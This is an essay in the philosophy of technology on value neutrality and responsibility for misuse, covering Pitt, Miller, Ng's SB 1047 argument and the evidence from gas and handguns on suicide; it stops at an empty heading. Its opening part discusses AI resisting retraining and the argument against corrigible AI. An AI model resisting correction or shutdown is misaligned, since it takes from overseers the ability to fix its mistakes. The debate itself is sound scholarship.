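# Whether Any Design Can Be Neutral, and Whether Things That Could Be Misused Should Be Built

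## The argument, the objection and the reply

An old question in the ethics of technology is whether a person should refrain from building something because others could misuse it. The answer depends partly on whether one thinks designs are neutral. If they are, the good and evil come from the users, and the maker bears little responsibility. But a maker whose design favours some uses or some people has already influenced the outcome by the time anyone uses it.

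According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Francis Bacon wrote about technology with almost unmixed approval in his fantasy *New Atlantis* (1627), and this optimism lasted well into the nineteenth century. Karl Marx, for example, did not blame the steam engine or the spinning mill for the vices of the capitalist economy. Attitudes began to change with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans all machines and makes it a capital crime to own one or try to build one. An argument has convinced its people that machines will keep improving until they replace mankind as the dominant species. They fear the machines themselves, whereas the question of misuse is about what people do with them.

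That question has come up again in a debate about corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets the people in charge of it correct, retrain or shut it down. The entry *Corrigibility* in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum that discusses AI, explains why designers would have to build in this property deliberately. Most goals give an agent a reason to keep them. A machine that collects stamps would resist being changed to collect bottle caps, since it would then end up with fewer stamps. A corrigible machine would still allow the change, so its builders could fix their mistakes.

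Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a blog post about Anthropic's AI model Claude, answers a complaint from social media that people who worry about AI let no result count against their view. According to the complaint, they are alarmed if an AI fights retraining, and if it does not, they call it "easily turned evil". The post replies that alignment writers had argued for corrigibility since 2015 and had good reason to. But the concern that an AI that doesn't fight retraining could easily be turned evil is a serious argument in its own right.

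### The exchange

Opponents of corrigibility argue that particular people, rather than humanity as a whole, will build any very powerful AI, and will do so on the orders of others. An AI that accepts correction will accept it from these people or from whoever replaces them. It will therefore serve whoever controls it, and everyone else has little reason to assume that the controllers will share their aims. *Unconditional Corrigibility Is Dangerous* states more bluntly that once the AI is powerful enough, whoever controls it "is effectively dictator anyway".

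A critic objects that the same reasoning would count against building anything for one's own use. A car's owner is not its designer, just as an ordinary person will not be the designer of a powerful AI. The car does what its designer wants, and it does what the owner wants only so far as pleasing the owner is useful to the designer. Yet the critic assumes, reasonably, that people do no wrong by building and buying cars. An argument that rules out cars along with AI proves too much, because anyone who accepts it must also accept that building and buying cars is wrong, which is plainly false.

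The defender agrees that the argument is general and thinks it should be. On this view, nobody should build anything that could do very bad things under the control of people the builder does not trust to refrain from them. This rules out building a nuclear weapon if the builder expects it to end up with anybody who might use it unwisely, but it permits cars, which the defender thinks cannot do anything really bad. The defender has kept a claim about danger and trust but quietly dropped the idea that the critic attacked, that a thing is suspect merely because other people's purposes shape it.

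Cars and nuclear weapons are easy examples because they lie near opposite ends of a scale. Printing with movable type is a harder one. The printer arranges separate metal letters into a page, inks them, prints from them and then reuses them for the next page. This made copies of every kind of text far cheaper, whether a medical handbook or a call to massacre. A pamphlet can reach thousands of people, but unlike a bomb, it does most of its harm through the choices of its readers. Someone who applied the defender's test to an early printer would have to decide whether such harm counts as harm that the press could do.

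### The premises

Whether the objection succeeds depends on which rule the argument contains. The critic attacks a version with the broad rule that no one should build anything other people could control for their own ends.

1. A controllable thing does what its controllers want.
2. Other people, who have ends of their own, could control this thing.
3. Nobody should build anything that other people could control for their own ends.
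4. Therefore nobody should build this thing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the factual premises are true for nearly every artifact. Thieves steal cars, for example, and governments seize printing presses. So anyone who thinks it is permissible to build cars has to reject the broad rule. The defender replaces it with the narrow rule that builders should not make something that could do very great harm if they expect it to come under the control of people they do not trust with it.

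1. A controllable thing does what its controllers want.
2. This thing could do very great harm.
3. Its builder expects it to come under the control of people whom the builder does not trust with it.
4. Nobody should build what could do very great harm if they expect it to come under the control of people they do not trust with it.
5. Therefore the builder should not build this thing.

The broad rule forbids building anything that others could take control of. The narrow rule forbids building something only if the builder expects untrusted people to take control of it and the possible harm is very great. The defender believes a car can't do enough harm to meet the second condition. A nuclear weapon easily can, so whether the narrow rule forbids building one depends on who the builder expects to control it.

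The rule depends on the builder's own trust, so two engineers with the same plans can both apply it correctly and reach opposite verdicts because one trusts the government that is paying and the other does not. How much trust the rule demands is also unclear. The defender speaks at one point of people who might do very bad things and at another of people who might act unwisely, which also covers people who mean no harm. Almost anyone might make an unwise decision about a nuclear weapon, so on the second wording the narrow rule comes close to a flat ban on such weapons, and the condition about trust makes almost no difference. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* amounts to a flat ban of this kind. It sets no condition about who holds the product, although the magazine's summary of the article does complain that society is handing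 such power to "ruthless private companies".

The defender's treatment of cars contains a small logical error. The narrow rule gives a sufficient reason not to build something. If cars do not meet its conditions, it follows only that this rule does not forbid them, and some other rule still might. To conclude that cars are permissible, the defender must also claim that nothing else counts decisively against them. This is probably true, but the argument about misuse does not establish it.

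The comparison with cars has another weakness. Opponents of corrigibility mostly object to making AI controllable, not to building it at all. Many assume that somebody will build it, and they would prefer an AI with good values of its own to one that takes its values from whoever is in charge. Buyers of ordinary cars don't have to choose between a car they can control and one with good values.

### Misuse, dual use and two kinds of neutrality

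Misuse here means using a thing to do serious wrong, whether or not its builder intended or foresaw that use. A man who stabs his neighbour with a kitchen knife misuses it. A cook who cuts her own thumb does not, and neither does someone who opens a paint tin with the blade, even if its maker would object. A soldier who fires a missile at a crowded market misuses it even if its makers intended it for such targets.

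A thing or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both good and harmful purposes. A knife sharp enough to cut an onion can also cut skin. Similarly, knowledge of anatomy helps a surgeon and could help a murderer.

A design is neutral between uses if it makes good uses no more and no less likely than bad ones. A dual-use design can serve both but may still favour one. A kitchen knife's shape suits chopping, though it can also kill, and a cutler can change that shape to make stabbing more or less likely. Rounding off the point makes the knife worse for stabbing and hardly worse for chopping vegetables, while grinding a second edge and fitting a guard above the handle makes the design favour stabbing.

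A design is neutral between controllers if it serves no person's will more than another's, including its maker's. A kitchen knife comes close to this, because it cuts for whoever holds it, whether cook or burglar, and its maker cannot prevent the wrong person from using it. So a design can be very nearly neutral between controllers and still favour some uses over others. By contrast, an AI that obeyed only its developer might be equally good at helpful and harmful work but far from neutral between controllers.

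The critic's objection is mainly about neutrality between controllers. It depends on the car serving its designer first and its owner second, as the AI would, and not on the car being dangerous. If that were enough to condemn a thing, it would condemn nearly everything people make for one another. The defender's reply is mainly about neutrality between uses. The defender does not dispute that cars serve their designers, but asks how bad the bad uses could be. The narrow rule's condition about trust does involve controllers, but only as people who might choose the bad uses. The critic and the defender can therefore both be right about a good deal, since it may be true both that no car is neutral between its designer and its owner and that this is no reason to stop making cars.

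The defender's examples support the case less well than they appear to. In *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, Wittasek (2026) writes that cars kill about 39,000 Americans a year, some 7,000 of them pedestrians. He also retells a thought experiment that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put to first-year law students. An evil god offers people a pleasanter life in exchange for the deaths of a thousand young people every year, whom the god will pick at random. Nearly all the students refused the bargain. Calabresi then asked them how cars were different. When he wrote the story down in 1985, cars were killing some 55,000 Americans a year.

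The defender can fairly reply that few of the drivers in those figures meant any harm, so most of the deaths are not misuse, and that no single driver can do as much harm as a single bomb. But the narrow rule, as worded, refers to very great harm without requiring that anyone intend it, and it does not specify whether to count the harm from one car or from all cars. Many people also do not trust sixteen-year-olds with cars.

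Nuclear weapons raise the opposite difficulty. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, suggests that the atomic bomb has plausibly limited the risk of another world war, because direct conflict between nuclear powers could now be suicidal, though he notes that humanity's survival so far is no guarantee. If he is right, nuclear weapons have done some good even in untrusted hands, though they are the defender's clearest example of something nobody should build for such hands. Neither condition of the narrow rule concerns benefits, so anyone who thinks benefits must count will want a different rule.

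Some people accept the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts contain no values and only their uses can be good or bad. They conclude that users are responsible for misuse. Others maintain that every design favours some uses and some people, so no maker can claim to be neutral. A third group defends a narrow rule that nobody should build very dangerous things if they expect untrusted people to get them. A fourth group would weigh a thing's harms against its benefits and change the design where they can, rather than build it as it is or give it up.

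## The view that tools are neutral and users answer for misuse

People usually defend the value-neutrality thesis with an example. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes two. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush someone's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas, while torturers have used pop music played on repeat. Such examples lead easily to the view that when a tool does harm, its user should answer for it. Many people take this view for granted, but few philosophers have argued for it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech, in his 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill."

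### Pitt's argument

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, rejects the value-neutrality thesis but sets out Pitt's argument for it roughly as follows.

1. If artifacts contain values in any sense that is not trivial, people must be able to identify those values empirically, from the artifacts themselves.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

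Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, when that endorsement motivates them to act. A woman who values punctuality, for instance, sets out early. On this definition a value needs someone to hold it, and a clock can't hold one because it can't endorse anything. Critics reply that the value is what people endorse, not the act of endorsing.

Pitt does not openly defend the first premise. Miller traces it to Pitt's pragmatism, the view that a distinction is meaningless unless it makes a practical difference. If nobody could ever tell whether a bridge contained a value, it would make no difference to anyone whether it did.

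For the second premise, Pitt discusses the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that the New York planner Robert Moses made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on them away from the beaches. Historians dispute this, but Pitt's objection doesn't depend on the history. He asks his opponents to point to the value on the blueprint. They can point to the height of the overpass, but that is a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in the drawing shows that one is a value and the other is ordinary engineering. Pitt doesn't think the finished bridge shows a value either, since it consists of bricks and stones, and he asks what colour a value is and how much it weighs. The bridge's effects might not reveal Moses's values either, because bus makers could have responded by selling lower buses, which would have carried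 the same passengers to the beach.

Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and students may see it as a symbol of everything good about the university. It would seem arbitrary to call any one of these values the stadium's own. And if the university gained its prestige by neglecting academic standards, Pitt doubts that the stadium would embody a good value.

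The last step addresses the remaining sense in which technology could have values. Pitt draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Miller illustrates the point with engineers who can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or a much cheaper new one. How sure they need to be that the new method is safe depends on how they weigh cost against safety. Pitt grants that technology has values in this sense, because people's decisions went into it, but he thinks the claim is trivial because all human decisions involve values in this way.

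He has a moral reason for insisting on this. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes, and he thinks people who blame a machine for what they did with it are evading responsibility. Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, shares this worry and offers a simple model that separates tools from values. Iba treats the world as a set of possible situations, linked by the actions people can take. A new tunnel from A to B adds a link. The tunnel has no value in itself, and people reveal their own values when they choose to go through it. This describes the traveller's position well, but digging the tunnel was also an action, and whoever dug it chose to make B easier to reach.

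### The version of 2023

Pitt returned to the subject in "Value-Free Technology?", a short chapter in Robson and Tsou's *Technology Ethics* (2023), where it is paired with an opposing chapter by David Morrow. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) compare the two chapters and side with Pitt. According to them, he now makes two separate arguments.

Pitt first argues that technology in general does not exist. There are particular phones and telescopes, and "technology" is a name for the connected things that people need in order to do something. To do modern science, for example, they need laboratories, money, trained graduates and journals. Pitt thinks such a collection is not an independent entity, so it can't have values of its own. An opponent might reply that it is still biased towards the tasks it makes easier. Pitt answers that its purposes come from people and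 change over time. Nobody planned the food supply system, which grew by trial and error. Even the carefully planned exploration of the Moon opened up possibilities that its planners had not considered, such as men and women living together on a space station.

This argument has little bearing on misuse, because someone deciding whether to build a bomb is deciding about a particular object, and Pitt agrees that particular objects exist. His second argument, that values belong to people and show in what they do, does apply to such objects. A woman who often praises honesty but constantly lies doesn't really value honesty. A gun does nothing of its own accord that could show a value. If one person hunts for food with it and another commits murder, the only values anyone can find in either case are the user's.

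Pitt would ask how people can make sure they use technology well, instead of asking whether it has values. He gives this responsibility to individuals, society and institutions, and he expects governments to restrict harmful uses by law. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi nevertheless infer that developing a technology is never inherently immoral, and that responsibility lies with its users, broadly defined to include institutions. But if a defence ministry must answer for choosing a weapon, it seems that the firm that chose to design it should answer for that choice too.

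### Unforeseen uses and the electric motor

Two other arguments for excusing makers don't depend on a theory of what values are. One is that makers can't foresee most of what people will do with their inventions. Heyndels notes that, by most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others used it that way. If people answer only for what they could have foreseen, and makers can foresee very little, then makers answer for very little.

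This argument works best when the misuse surprises the maker. Makers often know that somebody will misuse a product, even if they don't know who or when. A gunmaker can't name the customer who will commit a murder, but should expect that at least one will. The narrow rule requires only this general foresight. Makers can also be ignorant because they never tried to find out, and Heyndels argues that they are sometimes to blame for that.

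Being unable to foresee how an invention will be used also makes it harder to defend by its benefits, since that defense requires predicting that most of its uses will be good.

The other argument is about who should prevent misuse. It played a large part in the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), a newsletter piece by the computer scientist and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng, attacked the bill while the legislature was still considering it. Ng distinguishes a technology, which people can apply to many problems, from an application, which someone makes to meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close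 down or make motors too small to be very useful. There might then be fewer guided bombs, but there would also be no dialysis machines. He would rather have regulators examine blenders and bombs separately, and ban some kinds of munitions outright.

Ng repeated the argument in *Time* in August, adding that a pencil manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that the bill would have affected, took much the same position in *Artificial Intelligence*, where it recommends prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors instead of regulating the technology's development.

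The legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Kohler and Klaus (2024) report that he supported its safety objectives and announced a new effort to work on guardrails. In his veto message, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, which partly resembles Ng's argument. A year later Newsom signed a different law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't make them generally liable for what their users do, but it regulates the developers of a general-purpose technology, which Ng had said the law should not do.

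Ng's division of labour has a good deal in its favour. A company that makes dialysis machines knows what they are for, who will be attached to them and what happens if the motor stops. The motor's manufacturer may know none of this, so it makes sense to apply most of the safety rules to the company that makes the machines.

But Ng's imaginary law is much broader than the bill he was attacking. It makes manufacturers liable if anyone uses a motor to cause harm, whereas by his own account the bill covered damage on the scale of $500 million. The defender's reply about cars, that the rule covers only very great harm, works here too. Ng also says that good uses of AI vastly outnumber bad ones. Even if they do, the number of uses is a poor measure of harm, because one guided bomb can do more damage than many blenders can make up for.

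The comparison also depends on how much work it takes to do harm with the technology. A bomb-maker who starts with an electric motor has to add explosives and a guidance system, and the law can intervene at each stage. With some general-purpose technologies, a user can do harm almost directly, and there is no separate manufacturer in between to regulate. Ng acknowledges that people can remove or get round the training that makes AI models refuse harmful requests, and he concludes that it would be unreasonable to hold developers liable for failing to prevent misuse. Someone who accepts the narrow rule could instead treat the same fact as a reason not to build a model that could do very great harm and that nobody can make safe.

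Ng's principle would offer little defense to the builder of a nuclear weapon anyway, because a bomb is an application, and Ng thinks that governments may ban applications. His principle doesn't depend on Pitt's theory of values, since rules about applications could be sensible even if motors did contain values.

### From neutrality to permission

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said he and his colleagues built them because scientists believe it is good to give mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world", for mankind to use according to its own values. Baird (2000) quotes the passage in *Organic Necessity*, an essay on Pitt.

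Even if the bomb was neutral, its builders may still have been wrong to build it. Suppose a man runs into a knife shop, shouts that he is going to kill his brother and asks for a knife. The shopkeeper would be wrong to sell him one, even though the knife is no worse than any other in the shop. The fault is in the shopkeeper's decision to sell. Pitt can't consistently object to this argument, because he locates values in people and their decisions rather than in objects, and building something is a decision.

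In Miller's discussion of the Nazi death camps, someone who thinks artifacts are neutral can still tell an engineer not to build one, since the engineer should expect people to use it for murder. Miller accepts that this is a reason, but thinks it weaker than the one available to someone who believes the camp itself embodies evil. He argues that if the camp were neutral, it would have to have good uses too, and the engineer would need to weigh them against the bad ones, whereas if it is evil there is nothing to weigh, just as nobody excuses slavery because it lowers prices. He also imagines survivors of a zombie plague considering building gas chambers for the zombies. A desperate enough emergency might justify this if artifacts are neutral, but not if gas chambers for mass killing are inherently evil.

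Expected misuse may be a stronger reason not to build something than Miller suggests. Even if artifacts contain no values, as the value-neutrality thesis holds, one could still have a thousand likely bad uses for every good one. An engineer who weighed the likely uses of a death camp would decide not to build it. The decision could in principle change if the facts did, but this seems right for most artifacts.

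The view needs a further premise about responsibility to get from neutrality to permission, most obviously that makers do not answer for harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. Whether makers are excused would depend almost entirely on this premise, because it would excuse gunmakers even if guns contain values, provided that somebody else pulls the trigger, and if it is false, calling the gun neutral doesn't excuse them. The case of the cutler suggests that it is false, at least as a rule without exceptions.

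Pitt's worry about blame does not supply the missing premise. He fears that people will excuse themselves by blaming machines, but blaming a gunmaker is blaming a person, and a murderer is no less guilty because somebody knowingly sold him the weapon. Miller points out that makers can use neutrality as an excuse too. Weapons companies say that they merely provide neutral tools. At the Nuremberg trials, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as having dealt only with technical matters. He later admitted to exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, which he attributed to the apparent moral neutrality of technology.

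The view that tools are neutral can give makers more reason to worry about who will use them. Project Syndicate's *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* argues that because any technology can serve good or bad ends, what matters is who controls it, what they want and what regulations apply to them. A builder who accepted this would have to find out, before building something, who was likely to end up with it, as the narrow rule also requires.

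## The view that every design favours some uses and some people

Critics of the value-neutrality thesis often say that no technology is neutral, but they mean different things. Some mean that artifacts embody values. Others mean that artifacts change how people behave by making certain actions easier, even if what people want stays the same. Still others mean that makers can keep control of a thing after they sell it. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a hammer might make it easier to break a window without embodying any values or remaining under its maker's control.

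### Whether artifacts embody values

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argued in 2014 that a sea dike embodies the value of safety. A dike is for protecting people from floods, and it is hard to say how that differs from keeping them safe. A kitchen knife is for cutting, which is separate from any good that results, such as a healthy dinner. According to Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, van de Poel and Kroes hold that a thing embodies a value if its designers designed it for the sake of that value and its physical properties can promote that value in suitable circumstances. A dike that meets both conditions embodies safety even if somebody opens its gates in a storm and floods the village behind it.

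Michael Klenk, whose objections Tollon adopts, thinks this account gives too much weight to designers' intentions. Nobody can change what a designer intended, so an artifact could lose the value it started with but never acquire a new one. Two engineers could also make identical machines for different purposes, and then it would be unclear whose purpose counted. Heyndels answers the first objection by counting users' intentions too. He thinks that if designers made a thing for a bad purpose but people mostly use it for a good one, it comes to embody a different value.

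Miller proposes a test that he calls the Values-Principle. An artifact embodies a value if it meets these conditions:

1. It has a function that is itself value-laden.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. Nothing else reasonably justifies giving it those features.

One of Miller's examples is phone hardware that reportedly makes people look more attractive in selfies, for instance by blurring their wrinkles. If some of that hardware is useful for nothing else, he argues, it embodies social and aesthetic values. The test can also be applied to another of his examples, a city bench with high bars between the seats. Miller says anyone who considers why the bars are there will see that they stop people from sleeping on the bench, which he thinks reveals values hostile to the homeless. A city council might answer that the bars help old people stand up.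 If that reasonably justifies bars of that height, the bench fails the third condition. It could still embody a value, because Miller says passing his test is only one way for an artifact to do so.

The Nazi death camps pass the test much more clearly. The philosopher Eric Katz examined their equipment in 2005, and Miller summarises what he found. The furnaces had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to burn bodies faster. They had no ornament, and they mixed the ashes of different people, since no families would come to collect them. The designers planned the gas chambers for rapid killing and secrecy. An ordinary crematorium has no use for this combination of features, and it is hard to think of an innocent building that would.

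### Miller's answers to Pitt

Pitt argued that artifacts are neutral because an artifact embodies a value only if people can identify the value from it, and he thought they couldn't. Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, he imagines a blind woman who admires great archers. An archer may embody excellence even though she can't recognise it in him. Miller adds that values in technology often have their effect because people overlook them. A law to keep Black New Yorkers off a beach would probably have met opposition, but few people notice the height of a bridge.

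Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks these replies fail. The blind woman might judge an archer by how he talks about archery or how long he takes to shoot. Even if she couldn't, other people could. And people could still notice a value they rarely notice if they looked. To refute the requirement, Miller would need a value in an artifact that nobody could ever identify, and he doesn't offer one.

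Miller has a stronger reply to Pitt's claim that nobody can find values in artifacts. Sometimes the designers write them down. The design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Where there are no documents, an investigator can ask why a feature is there, which is how Winner came to study the Long Island overpasses. Pitt might object that this is reasoning and not observation, but Miller replies that scientists also need theory to make sense of what they see. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron would have been little more than water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

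Miller also answers Pitt's question about whose values a football stadium would contain. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars even if one shopper doubts it, because enough other people agree. Similarly, a flag over the White House embodies national values whatever any one passer-by thinks of it. The stadium is less clear-cut, but its size still limits what people can plausibly take it to mean, because a university that cared nothing for football would not have built one so large.

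According to Heyndels, the two sides talk past each other because they start from different ideas of what an artifact is. Pitt, who finds only bricks and pavement in a bridge, describes it as a physical object, while his critics describe it as something people made to do a job. Heyndels thinks the physical description leaves out what an artifact is for, which every engineer needs to know. Without knowing what a car is for, one cannot tell from its masses and shapes what would count as a malfunction. Historians and sociologists regularly find out what things are for, and people can then judge whether the purpose was good. Pitt asked how much a value weighs, but he would presumably agree that bridges have functions, which have no weight either.

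This seems a good answer to Pitt, but it shows less than critics of neutrality sometimes suppose. As Heyndels interprets him, Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a single counterexample refutes him. It does not show that every artifact embodies values, since the death camps could embody evil while hammers and paper clips embody no values.

Pitt also said that technology has values only in the trivial sense that every human decision does. Miller replies that engineers' decisions last unusually long. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water mains and electric cables. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. Such old machines are hard to replace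 partly because the people who understood them have left.

Laws and customs can also last a long time, so the difference is one of degree. But Pitt asks only that a distinction make some practical difference, and this one does. A passenger in a wheelchair still can't reach the platform, even if everyone who now runs the subway wants her to.

### The bridges on Long Island

Most discussions of values in artifacts mention Winner's story that Robert Moses built about two hundred low bridges to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Miller accepts the story for the sake of argument. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, checked its source, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and found that the story rested on two interviews.

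One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Nearly half a century after the event, Koppelman told Caro that he had stopped at a bridge, bought a yardstick and measured eleven feet of clearance at the kerb. His measurement shows that the bridges were low, which nobody disputes, but not why they were built that way.

Joerges offers a more ordinary explanation for the low bridges. Parkways throughout the United States already excluded buses, trucks and other commercial traffic, with one apparent exception near Washington. Moses had no need to build for vehicles that could not legally use the road, and higher bridges would have cost much more. People without cars could also reach the Long Island beaches by railway or by the island's dense network of ordinary roads. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist" who left existing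 race and class relations as they were, and notes that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, but he doubts that Moses used the bridges to keep anyone out.

The story has also changed as people retold it. Joerges found versions in which Moses was an architect and the parkways were the only way to the beaches. Even Winner, in *A Baleia e o Reator*, a preface to the second edition of his book, places the bridges on the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways. The preface has a sounder example in the walls of ancient Athens. They sheltered whoever was behind them, but they also changed what other cities expected, because Athens's allies could see that the city was prepared to defend itself without their help.

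If Joerges is right, the bridges fail Miller's own test even if Moses was a racist, because the ban on buses and the cost of building higher are reasonable justifications for their height. But the bridges would still have effects that nobody intended. If New York had later allowed buses on the parkways, tall buses would not have fitted under the bridges. And a road reserved for private cars favours car owners, whatever its builder thought of people without cars.

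A design can disadvantage people even if nobody intended it to. Miller gives the example of an HP camera. In a popular 2009 video, a white woman and a Black man showed that its software followed her face but not his. Miller thinks such cases reveal unspoken assumptions about who the users will be. Heyndels goes further and says the technology is unfair because it adds to an existing inequality, even if its designers had no bad intention.

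So the value-neutrality thesis is probably false, at least in Pitt's strong form. But its falsity helps surprisingly little in deciding what to do about misuse. The dangerous features of a dual-use thing usually serve a legitimate purpose. A kitchen knife needs a sharp edge to cut onions, so it passes Miller's test however many people misuse it. The things that fail his test are those designed for a bad purpose, and hardly anyone needs an argument about misuse by others to object to those.

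### How designs change what people do

An invention could make people behave worse even if its maker had no bad purpose and it embodied no bad value. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, defends this claim with a simple economic model. He first states the neutrality thesis in a form his model can test. In this version, an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have "vicious" preferences, meaning ones for which they deserve condemnation, or don't know what they are doing.

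Morrow treats an invention as something that lowers the cost of reaching a goal, where cost includes time and effort as well as money. His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a show at her local theatre is worth 6, and each hour of travel takes 1 off that value. The six-hour round trip reduces the value of Broadway to 4, so she sees the local show. If a fast train cuts the round trip to two hours, Broadway is worth 8 and she goes. The train changes her behaviour by changing what her options cost, while her tastes stay the same.

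The same mechanism can lead decent people into harm. Emptying a large fishery is hard with traditional gear but easy with industrial trawlers. Every crew would be better off if they all held back, but a crew that holds back alone loses its catch and saves nothing, because the others will take the fish. So they all overfish, although none wants the fish to disappear. Morrow thinks nuclear weapons created a similar trap, in which each great power had reason to arm, but annihilation became more likely when they all did. Other inventions make it easier to give in to impatience. Television offers an easy evening now, and people give up learning an instrument or a language that would have rewarded them more in the long run.

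One could object that these people are still at fault, since the crews are selfish and the viewers lazy. Morrow replies that morality can't demand constant sacrifice, especially when a sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds that these failings are so widespread that designers should treat them as part of the world they design for. Blaming only human weakness would be like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on people's susceptibility to poison. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) disagrees in part, arguing that a fisherman who knows he is helping to destroy the fishery deserves some blame, as does someone who knowingly wastes whole afternoons on streaming.

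The essay may well be right about the fisherman, but this affects only who is to blame. The same crew is still more likely to overfish with a trawler than with a rowing boat and a hand line. A builder who wants to predict what will happen needs to know this, whoever is to blame.

Morrow suggests an extension of his model that fits misuse better. Most people who are tempted to do wrong are also somewhat averse to it, and he would represent this aversion as a penalty for acting badly. Suppose a man would gain 5 from a fraud, but the effort would subtract 3 and his conscience another 4. He stays honest, because the fraud would leave him 2 worse off. If a tool cuts the effort to 0, the fraud would leave him 1 better off, so he commits it, even though his greed and his conscience have not changed.

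Klenk reaches a similar view by way of psychology. He says that artifacts have affordances, which are the actions an object makes possible or more likely for someone in a given situation. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult and shelter to a cat. Klenk argues that an artifact has value of its own if it helps people do something valuable, whatever its designer intended. Tollon adds that affordances differ in force. A glass of water affords drinking to everybody, but far more strongly to a thirsty person. He also thinks that an AK-47 affords killing more strongly than a small handgun does, because its designers meant it to be as lethal as possible.

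How strongly a weapon encourages its use seems to depend a good deal on who is carrying it. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and wrote that it made him feel like a superhero. Canada knew that if he kept carrying it, he would eventually pull the trigger. Tollon's comparison also leaves out how easy a weapon is to reach. A small handgun is less lethal than an AK-47, but it can be kept in a bedside drawer.

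### Evidence from gas and handguns

If these models are right, changing a thing can change how much harm people do with it, even if their motives stay the same. Two bodies of evidence about suicide are relevant. Suicide is not misuse in the sense used here, but researchers have good records of both the means and the deaths.

British homes once burned coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. During the 1960s the gas industry moved to cheaper processes that produced less carbon monoxide, and then to natural gas, which contains none. The industry was not trying to prevent suicide, so the change was close to an experiment. *The Coal Gas Story* (Kreitman, 1976) compared British suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 by age, sex and method. Suicides by domestic gas fell markedly in every group as the gas became less poisonous. Suicides by other methods rose in some groups, which suggests that some people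 found a substitute.

Most people who would have used gas to kill themselves evidently did not switch to another method. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that gas accounted for more than 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and for almost none by 1975. Over the same years, total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, about 35 per cent, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

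These national figures can't show what any one person would have done with the old gas, and no one measured whether people's wish to die stayed the same. Better medical care or happier times might explain part of the fall. But either should also have reduced suicides by other methods, and the fall was concentrated in deaths from gas.

*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) tracked 26.3 million adults who had no record of owning a handgun when the study began in 2004. By the end of 2016, 676,425 of them had acquired one. After adjustment for differences such as age, men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned them at 7.2 times the rate of other women. The rates differed because owners killed themselves with guns far more often, at nearly 8 times the rate of non-owners among men and 35 times among women.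 Owners were no more likely to kill themselves by other methods.

The study did not assign handguns at random. Some people buy a gun because they already intend to kill themselves, and the risk was highest just after the purchase. That intention can't easily explain all of the owners' higher risk, since 52 per cent of their firearm suicides came more than a year after they first acquired a handgun. But owners may have differed from other people in ways the records missed. The study also compared people with and without handguns, so it doesn't show whether one design of handgun is safer than another. The gas figures are better evidence about design, because the same households went on cooking with a less dangerous product.

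It is uncertain how far either result extends to people who mean to harm others. A suicidal crisis can pass quickly, so an obstacle that delays someone for an hour may save a life, but a government that wants a weapon can spend years getting round one. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that designs are neutral between uses. Gas without carbon monoxide was as good for cooking as the old gas but much harder to use for suicide, and a design neutral between uses could not have been improved in that way.

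### Control after the sale

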